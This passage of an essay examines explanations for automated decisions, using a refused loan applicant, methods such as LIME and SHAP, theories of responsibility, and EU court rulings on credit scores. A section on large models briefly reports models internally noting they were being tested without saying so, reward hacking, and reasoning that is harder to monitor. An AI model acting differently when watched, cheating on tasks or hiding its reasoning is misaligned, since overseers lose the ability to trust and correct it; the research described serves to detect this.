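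Complicated models are also prone to data-entry errors. If clerks type in 130 facts per form and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check a model with three rules in a minute. Similarly, a bank that used a short points sheet could show an applicant that an unpaid debt had lowered her score by a point, and she could reply that she paid it last year.

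Rudin accepts that readable models take more effort to build and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Her evidence comes mostly from data in tables. She thinks some kinds of interpretability are possible for images too, but nobody has replaced a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, with a list of three rules. COMPAS is also an imperfect example because its opacity is what Burrell calls secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

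She proposed a legal ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that organisations should have to show that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. Requiring this proof seems reasonable for a bank with a table of incomes and debts.

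### Explaining a model from outside

A bank that keeps its complex model can apply a post-hoc method. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* The software makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting some words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. In symbols, the explanation of case x is the simple model g that minimises

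L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g show which features pushed the result up or down. They hold only near this one case, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the original model behaves very irregularly even there, no faithful explanation of this kind may exist.

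An example from the LIME paper shows why developers like the method. A program that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. The program would have failed on posts from anywhere else, but the test score didn't reveal this because the test posts had the same pattern.

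Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses them to divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds an applicant's features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the prediction. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

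Suppose the bank's average score is 0.80, and the caterer's score of 0.71 depends only on her debts and income. Knowing only her debts gives a score of 0.76, and knowing only her income gives 0.79.

| Order in which the features come in | Effect of debts | Effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Debts, then income | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Income, then debts | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.06 | −0.03 |

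The two averages add up to −0.09, exactly the gap between 0.80 and 0.71. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division in which the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The values are not easy to compute, because 20 features have over a million combinations. Software therefore samples the combinations and often assumes that the features are unrelated, although debts and income are related.

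*Counterfactual explanations* describe a change that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that she was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though she may find it more useful to learn of several changes than only the smallest. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The explanations don't have to convey the model's internal logic, because they describe how its output depends on facts about the applicant.

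Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all. She argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Any explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads in the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them. In her example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race might closely match those predictions and suggest that someone was rated high-risk because he is black, although the original model never used race. She prefers to call such explanations summaries of predictions.

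Her objection is strongest against explanations that use a second model to approximate the first. It is weaker against a counterfactual explanation, because the bank can rerun its own model with an income of £45,000 and see whether the answer changes. The result tells the applicant one true thing about the model but leaves out nearly everything else about how it works.

### Reading the inside of a large model

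Large language models have billions of adjustable weights but no table of named facts for researchers to start from. The introduction to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes research on model internals, says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, and researchers try to work out what these represent.

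For years, the most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. The two best-known industrial teams have since changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether the methods helped. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, from a long-term plan to understand models' mechanisms fully to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

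Researchers can now read some information in a model's activations that they could not read before. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

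Other tools detect something narrower, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this behavior. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, built detectors for the signal that can run while the model is working. Anthropic reports finding a kind of workspace inside Claude that holds concepts absent from its output. The Jacobian lens, one method for reading out these concepts, averages measurements from many positions in a text, but some are so noisy that they spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by discarding the measurements that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. They asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

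The English descriptions can be fluent but wrong about a model's internals, which matters for anyone who wants to pass them on as reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewarded the two copies for rebuilding the activations, and nothing in the training explicitly rewarded faithful descriptions. Their tests do show that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is encouraging.

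Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model used it. The same method can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. If the bank had a language model read the caterer's covering letter, an investigator might discover that the model had inferred her gender. That would be a good reason to look for discrimination, but it would take a further experiment to show that the inference changed the recommendation.

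AI models' work is harder to understand when it is longer and more independent. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the DeepMind team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

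Investigators can sometimes use the tools to detect that a particular concept or warning sign was present at a particular moment, but the tools do not yet give a full account of how a large model reached a decision. Lindsey's reasons for continuing are close to the case for accountability. After several AI systems misbehaved, investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the company had to explain the causes to the public. Without a way to look inside the model, a company can rely only on what the model says.

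### Watching and stopping a system

Some oversight tools work without an understanding of how the model works. A log, for example, records the model's input, version and output, and what the clerk did with the output. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or send a case to a person. AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

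The bank might monitor its lending decisions by comparing predicted repayments with actual ones every month. This would catch the bad loans that complaints miss, because the comparison includes missed payments. It can't detect people who were wrongly refused, like the caterer, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. So the bank also needs complaints, or has to lend to a few people below the threshold to see whether they repay.

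Human review and shutdown give people the power to act on what they find. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide routine matters alone, require supervision for moderately risky ones and leave the most dangerous to people. They insist that human decisions take effect, so if a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the system must accept the correction and act on it. Shutting a system down also requires a replacement, or the bank's applicants will have to wait.

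If a model refuses too many people, a manager can pause it without understanding it. But she won't know whether the fault affects only the caterer, ten people or half the town, or when it is safe to switch the model back on.

### When the manager disagrees with the machine

Baum and colleagues try to combine the two camps' views. They want a person to be directly responsible for each decision, and they argue that this person usually needs an explanation from the system before anyone can fairly blame her for it. Their claim is therefore about blame as well as the duty to give an answer.

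They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who is using a ranking system to fill a senior post. The system puts April, a Black woman, in the top ten but outside the top three. Herbert has read the applications and would have put her in the top three because she has excellent grades from Yale, more relevant experience than most and work experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. An independent body has certified the system as reliable, though Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden biases.

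The system may be biased against women of colour, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, such as people with April's combination of qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Without an explanation, he can't tell which is true. Following the system may mean discriminating against her, and overruling it may hurt the company. Either choice is arbitrary, and he makes it without knowing what he is really doing. Baum and colleagues conclude that he fails the knowledge condition and is not directly to blame for the result.

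They therefore see a dilemma in putting a human in charge of an unexplained system. If Herbert agrees with the recommendation, the system has added nothing. If he disagrees and his own reasons are inconclusive, he cannot settle the matter responsibly. The first claim goes too far, because a second opinion that agrees with his can reasonably make him more confident. The second is more convincing, because disagreement is exactly when the system might improve his decision.

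In a footnote, they concede that Herbert could sometimes trust whichever of them has the better track record. They reply that the records may be equally good, and that in hiring it is hard to say who was right, since nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done. This reply would not help much for tasks where a system has a long record on outcomes that everyone can check.

On their view, Herbert needs a *reason explanation*, which states which pieces of information counted for or against April, how strongly, and which changed the force of others. He can then see whether he disagrees with the system about the facts or about what they mean. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree and as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but likes the idea of a rich and well-connected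 employee. A counterfactual such as "without the bribe, I would have recommended her" would not show him which of these roles the bribe played.

It isn't clear that software can provide such explanations. Baum and colleagues recognise that a network may contain no process that resembles reasoning, or one that is too scattered or complicated for people to grasp. They suggest building a simpler model that imitates the system on cases close to the one in question, as LIME does, and reading the reasons from it. Rudin distrusts such substitutes. The proposal needs explanations that are faithful as well as readable, because if the simpler model gets the reasons wrong, Herbert will feel able to take responsibility for a decision that he still does not understand.

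### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is a broader theory of what keeps people responsible. The phrase, which still has no agreed definition, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Liu and Xu trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven systematized the theory in 2018, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible when they act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

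Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for such control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system, including the people, rules and institutions around the machine, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. A self-driving car should get its passenger home in time for the football, but not by taking corners at high speed, because he also wants to arrive safely. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates that they are morally responsible for its behaviour. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber could not have satisfied tracing just by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. It would have had to train the driver for that role and build the car so that a driver could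 act in time.

Under the theory, the bank must therefore do more than open its model. Its lending has to respond to the right reasons, and someone at the bank must have the training and the means to take charge of that lending.

Kozlovski objects that reasons often fail to settle what to do. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either, since tossing a coin would not be a sensible way to choose. More information might not help. If such choices are common, telling a system to follow the relevant reasons leaves many of its decisions open.

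Supporters of tracking have proposed ways to narrow down which reasons count. One is to count only good reasons and ignore those that merely motivate the user. Another is to set moral limits in advance, for example that a car must never drive over a lawn except in an emergency. Both exclude some options without choosing among the rest. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a scale on which general aims such as safety can override immediate wishes. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car and fails to slow down for an obstacle, so the car takes control back. The rule works well in that case, but Kozlovski doubts that it would help an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, who must weigh justice, deterrence and reconciliation. A program could give each of these values a number, but the numbers would be more precise than the values are.

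Tracing has the same problem. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and shows the doctor that A's age counted in A's favour. That may be true, but other facts favoured B. The doctor cannot justify the choice unless she knows how the system weighed these facts against each other, and even then she may find that another weighting was just as reasonable. This is also an objection to Baum and colleagues, since an accurate list of reasons and their strengths may still not show why A should have come first. Kozlovski adds that when thousands of variables each contribute a little, there may be no short list of main reasons.

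A doctor deciding alone would face the same choice and have no better reasons for making it. But the designers settled the trade-off once for every patient, and the doctor may never learn that they did. Kozlovski suggests that a system might flag such cases and leave them to people, though the system won't be much use if they are common. The caterer's score avoids most of this problem because it estimates one thing that the bank can check, but setting the threshold at 0.80 still means weighing the bank's losses against the chances of people like her, and no calculation shows that 0.80 is better than 0.78.

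Santoni de Sio does not think tracing depends mainly on explanations. In a 2024 book that Kozlovski quotes, he calls explainability "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps. It is not sufficient because a clerk may read a perfect explanation and have no authority to act on it. The theory also leaves open whether a responsible person must know a system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves. If knowing how it usually behaves is enough, explanations are not always necessary.

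Baum and colleagues are less hopeful that such means can keep people responsible for fully autonomous systems. Knowing how the ranking system usually behaves would not tell Herbert whether it is being unfair to April. But they say only that explanations are often the best way to secure responsibility, and they allow exceptions for low-stakes decisions and for those too fast for anyone to review, as in some driving emergencies. So the two positions differ mostly on how often a person needs to know the reasons behind a single output.

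### Who holds the tools

Defenders of accountability can accept most of this and still object that it leaves out the caterer. A tool informs the person using it but does not oblige that person to tell her anything, listen to her reply or correct the mistake. In Baum and colleagues' example, the explanation appears on Herbert's screen. Baum and colleagues think April deserves an explanation and someone she can fairly blame, but the software gives her neither. She can get them only if the company tells her what Herbert saw.

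*Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that organisations often used explanations to troubleshoot their models but did not show them to users. That is a good use, and it may improve later decisions, but it does not inform the people already affected. Wachter and colleagues call for organisations to have a duty to give counterfactuals to everyone who receives an automated decision, but the counterfactual method alone does not create that duty.

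Even when anybody can read a model, there is no guarantee that anyone will listen to objections to it. The first CORELS rule predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record because of his age and sex. He can see this at once and may think it outrageous, but he needs a judge who will hear his objection and is free to depart from the prediction. Rudin does not expect technology to solve this. She points out that a prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a risk score while the company that sold the score loses nothing, and she turns to policy because secrecy is profitable.

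With large models, outsiders depend even more on what the developer chooses to reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for some open models, whose weights anyone can download. But a customer of a closed model sees only its outputs, and outsiders can't inspect its activations if the company keeps them private.

Better explanation tools could even give an organisation a reason not to use them. Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert becomes blameworthy once an explanation puts him in a position to know that he is discriminating. A company that expects to find something bad may therefore prefer not to obtain an explanation, or to repair the model quietly and leave April's rejection in place. An outside body that treats failure to investigate as negligence would remove much of this incentive, provided it has the power to demand the logs and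 enough staff to read them.

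## The case for tested reliability in place of explanations

The accountability and technical camps both want somebody to find out why the model gave the caterer 0.71. Defenders of a third view doubt that this is worth much. They would ask how often the model is right, who checked, and whether the bank has a good reason to use it at all. They think the bank may use a model that nobody understands if the answers are good enough, and that an explanation can't justify using it if they aren't.

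The best examples come from medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) presents several of them before criticising the view that tested reliability can replace explanations. The ethicist Alex John London points out that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work. If a hospital picks a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may believe an opaque system's output if a reliable process produced it, but they require more than a high test score to call a process reliable. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test, but it would fail their standard because experts know that faces are no guide to criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that investigators can find discrimination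 by comparing outcomes across groups, without examining how the model works internally.

### Three versions of a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. They therefore reject most of what Vredenburgh defends in *The Right to Explanation*. They consider three versions:

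- a right to an explanation of one bureaucratic decision, such as a refused benefit claim
- a right based on *public reason*, the idea that those in power must justify what they do by principles that citizens share
- a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions

They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. The loan case suggests how each of these could happen.

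For a single decision, if the caterer's file is wrong, the bank only has to show it to her, and she doesn't need an explanation of the model. Huang and Grote make a similar point about a mortgage refused because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. An explanation might mention the ratio, but asking the applicant to check the record is easier and more reliable. If the fault is in the model instead, it may be impossible to get a true explanation that the caterer could use.

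In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2018) accepts that opaque models threaten an organisation's ability to account for its decisions, but notes that many systems in use are readable models such as decision trees. A public agency could also defend an opaque system's purpose, data and error rates in terms that citizens share, without explaining how the system reached any particular output. People presumably want an explanation of the whole system because they want to know that it works and is fair. An auditor who runs 10,000 test cases through the model will probably learn more about that than a member of the public who reads a general description.

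Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. A central bank, for instance, sets interest rates with models that few borrowers could follow, and nobody owes a personal explanation to the builder who loses work as a result. Defenders could reply that the lender has judged the caterer, while the central bank has made no judgment about the builder. This may justify treating the two cases somewhat differently, but a human clerk who refuses a loan on a hunch has judged the applicant just as much.

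They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure something important, such as catching an unjustified decision about one person. But they think these cases are too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right. Huang and Grote reply that denying the right also has serious drawbacks, because it ignores individuals' agency. In the caterer's case, the auditor may protect her, but she can do nothing to protect herself.

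### Justifying a decision without explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think affected people are owed a justification. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he puts other people at risk and could have asked his doctor for a test.

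They argue that appeal courts assess normative reasons. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge secretly favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Likewise, they argue, we should ask whether good reasons support a model's decision, whatever went on inside the model. The comparison has limits, because courts sometimes set aside a ruling when the judge had a personal stake in the case. If the bank's model had marked the caterer down for being a woman, a respectable justification written afterwards would hide this. Krishnan's comparison of outcomes might reveal it, but only if the model did the same to enough other women.

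Babic and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations such as LIME's because they are presented as the reason behind a decision but usually don't give that reason. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such methods "insincere-by-design" in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. Someone who plans around a bank's explanation, or blames the bank because of it, may be relying on a factor that played no part in the decision.

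Babic and colleagues also argue that trust does not depend on understanding. Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Understanding a system can also reduce trust in it, as it would if a perfectly readable program for allocating organs cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They acknowledge in a footnote that institutions can abuse trust.

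In a hypothetical case, an opaque network reads a woman's lung scan and recommends a biopsy. When she asks why, her doctor cannot say what the network detected but can describe its results in a trial at several hospitals. Of every 100 people the network flagged, 20 had cancer. Radiologists alone missed more cancers, and the results were as good for women of her age. The biopsy causes a serious complication in about 1 case in 100, and early treatment would greatly improve her chances. She can weigh the chance of cancer against the risk of the biopsy, and she is free to refuse. This seems a good answer, although it doesn't explain how the network works. It helps that the biopsy will show whether the network was right about her, a check that people refused a loan don't get.

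Reliability alone does not make a use justifiable. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. However accurate the model is, the hospital still has to decide whether to tell patients the prediction. They also imagine a kidney queue in which the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the next 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom at number 57. It is hard to see what could justify Tom's place. A fair lottery could conceivably produce that order, but they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. They do not settle whether a justification should concern the process, the results or both, and they expect the answer to vary by context.

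They would not require a justification for every decision. High-frequency trades would need none, decisions about scarce medical care would probably always need one, and people affected by decisions in between could apply for one, much as they might appeal. They recognise that an organisation can invent a false justification or use one to placate people, but reply that it at least has to commit itself to a statement that others can examine.

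### What 95 in 100 tells a refused applicant

Suppose the bank's model is right about 95 applicants in 100, but it wrongly refuses the caterer, who would have repaid. The bank still has a serious defence. If its clerks used to be right about 90 in 100, the model has cut the mistakes from 100 to 50 in every 1,000 applications. Buijsman compares this reasoning to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which philosophers usually illustrate with a criminal trial. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure, even when the verdict is wrong. The bank could likewise argue that its refusal was justified because it followed a sufficiently reliable procedure, even though the caterer would have repaid.

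But the figure combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would not. Two models could both be right 950 times:

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused | 40 | 10 |
| Bad payers accepted | 10 | 40 |
| All refusals | 230 | 170 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 17% | 6% |

A refused applicant cares about the last row, where one model is nearly three times as bad as the other. The average can also hide poor accuracy for a small group. A model that is right about 97% of 900 employees and 77% of 100 self-employed people is right 95% of the time overall. These are good reasons to demand more detailed test results, and defenders of tested reliability can agree.

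The tests may also measure the wrong thing. Huang and Grote note that developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the model on a substitute, such as health costs in place of health needs. A model could predict costs correctly 95% of the time and still miss many people who need care.

Even a perfect set of test results would not show whether the model is wrong about the caterer. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from an explanation that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave him with too much, so the usual pattern does not fit him. He now has reason to think he belongs to the 5%. Without the explanation, he might never have thought to mention his condition, although he also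 needed medical knowledge that most people lack.

This looks like one of the cases that Karlan and Kugelberg concede, and how rare such cases are depends on whether one counts their share of all decisions or the number of people affected. A system that decides a million cases a year and is right 95% of the time makes 50,000 mistakes. If one in 50 of those mistakes could be found only through an explanation, that would affect 1,000 people a year. Whether their interest in an explanation gives everyone a right to one is a moral question. Courts let every defendant hear the evidence, though doing so changes the verdict in only some trials.

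Some lawyers want more than an error rate. In an interview for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, one participant from the American criminal justice system called an error rate the minimum a court needs. This participant would exclude evidence from an algorithm whose design nobody could explain, because "the law depends on reason, not on assumptions". Two others were also worried but did not think courts would exclude such evidence altogether.

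Publishing test results is a form of accountability, because a regulator can compare the figures with a standard and a journalist can ask why the self-employed do worse. But Bovens and *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* both require questioning, which publication alone doesn't provide. The caterer can read the figures, but nobody has to reply to her. Drug licensing includes something similar to this questioning, because a regulator can question the manufacturer and refuse approval. If lending models went through a process like this, banks would have to answer to experts acting on the caterer's behalf, though not to the caterer herself.

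### Accurate systems in fallible hands

Buijsman's main objection applies even if only outcomes matter. A model that is right 95 times in 100 in tests does not produce 95 right decisions in 100 if people use its output to make the decisions themselves. Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and gave them advice from a system that was 86% accurate. Participants got 53.9% right with the advice, compared with 55.5% without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

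People can also trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. They spent less time on the task and clicked less. If the bank buys a better model, its clerks may stop noticing the model's mistakes.

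One response is to take people out of the decision. The hotel system would have done far better alone, and Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, we can't object to it based on outcomes. But he thinks people's autonomy and their say in decisions matter too. Removing the clerk would also remove the person who might have noticed that the caterer's debt was already paid.

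It is less clear that explanations would solve the problem. In several studies that Buijsman cites, showing people which inputs mattered made little or no difference to their performance. He replies that these explanations did not help people understand the system, so the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. A few studies did find less overreliance when the explanations were designed to make answers easier to check. Nicolas Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on it more, even after it started making more mistakes. Overall, there is better evidence that accuracy is not enough than that explanations are the remedy.

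Buijsman's other argument is about correcting systems over time. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions a year. The first makes 50 mistakes every year. The second makes 70 in its first year, but its engineers understand its faults well enough to reduce that number by ten each year. The first would do better in a test at launch, but after five years both have made 250 mistakes in total, and the second is down to 30 a year.

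It is uncertain how often explanations would make this difference. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and people could guess why without looking inside the network. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Someone who accepts the bank's facts but disputes its reasoning also needs to know that reasoning. Buijsman admits that the hope for targeted repairs may be partly wishful, though he sees some promise in research on changing particular parts of a network.

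### Roles for a system nobody can read

Buijsman does not conclude that organisations must give up opaque AI for important decisions. They should avoid systems whose output is more or less the final decision, with a person left to check it. People should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI at all. He gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
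- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could send the patient for more tests. The AI replaced a second radiologist.
- A health insurer lets AI pay the claims that score highly. An employee examines the rest without AI assistance, so there is always somebody who can explain a rejection.

The bank could copy the insurer by lending automatically to everyone above 0.80 and sending the caterer's application to a loan officer who does not see her score. The officer would have to read her file and form a view, and could then give her the real reasons for a refusal. The insurer pays a sizable share of the claims that its staff review, so review can lead to approval. The officer would still know that every file on the desk had scored badly, which might encourage refusals. The insurer deals with this by presenting the claims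 to its staff as complicated cases that need human attention.

The arrangement adds expense and may reduce accuracy. With the strict model, officers would have to review 230 of every 1,000 applications. If they judge those cases better than the model does, the only drawback is the expense of their salaries. If they judge them worse, the bank can explain its decisions but makes more mistakes. A defender of tested reliability would then prefer to let the model decide, and the only argument for keeping the officers would be the applicants' interest in a hearing.

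## What the law obliges organisations to tell affected people

In many countries the caterer has a legal right to an explanation, although Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people have a general moral right to one. What she can demand depends on where she lives, how much the clerk was involved in the refusal and, in some places, whether the money was for her business or for herself.

The EU has the most developed rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over the information that organisations have about them. Two of its articles matter most here:

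- Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision.
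- Article 15 lets people see their own data, whoever or whatever made the decision. Point (1)(h) of the article adds that people subject to automated decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for them.

If the caterer's file lists a debt that she has paid, the general right to see her data is more useful, because she can ask for the file and have the entry corrected without showing that any decision was automated.

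Her right to an explanation of the model's logic is harder to establish because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a clerk declined her loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that guidelines from European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies if the clerk declines every loan the software recommends declining. It probably doesn't apply if he reads her file and forms his own view, and then the bank may no longer have to explain the model's logic at all. The GDPR in effect accepts a human decision-maker in place of an explanation, which seems optimistic given that Dell'Acqua's recruiters paid less attention when their software was better.

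### When a score is already a decision

Many lenders buy their scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency whose customers include banks, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered these scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

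A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

If the court had accepted that last point, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates a score. This is a two-party version of Thompson's problem of many hands, since one company knew how the score was calculated and the other had the power to lend. The CJEU avoided this outcome by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court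 that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. Rijo reports that the European Commission has since tried to change that reading. Its November 2025 proposal would turn the article into a list of cases in which organisations may make automated decisions. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original text as the law.

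### What counts as meaningful information

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

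A court in Vienna, asked to enforce CK's right to an explanation, appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

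The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles people to this much information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that an organisation does not meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that people need the information mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do either properly if they don't understand the reasons for it. In Burrell's terms, publishing the formula would have ended the secrecy, but CK would still have faced lay incomprehension.

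The judges compared translations. The Dutch text requires useful information and the Romanian relevant information, while the German and English words suggest information that is both intelligible and valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

The agency must explain to CK the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, however complex the calculation. The CJEU suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The caterer's bank might therefore comply by listing the data it used and telling her that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan, even if this does little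 to prove that the refusal was wrong.

The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real profile of CK differed from the flattering one it sent her, the company must give her the real one and explain how it produced that profile. A plausible story about equal weights would not be enough. But the judgment did not give CK everything she would need to test the explanation herself, such as the other people's scores the expert had asked for.

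### Who gets to see a trade secret

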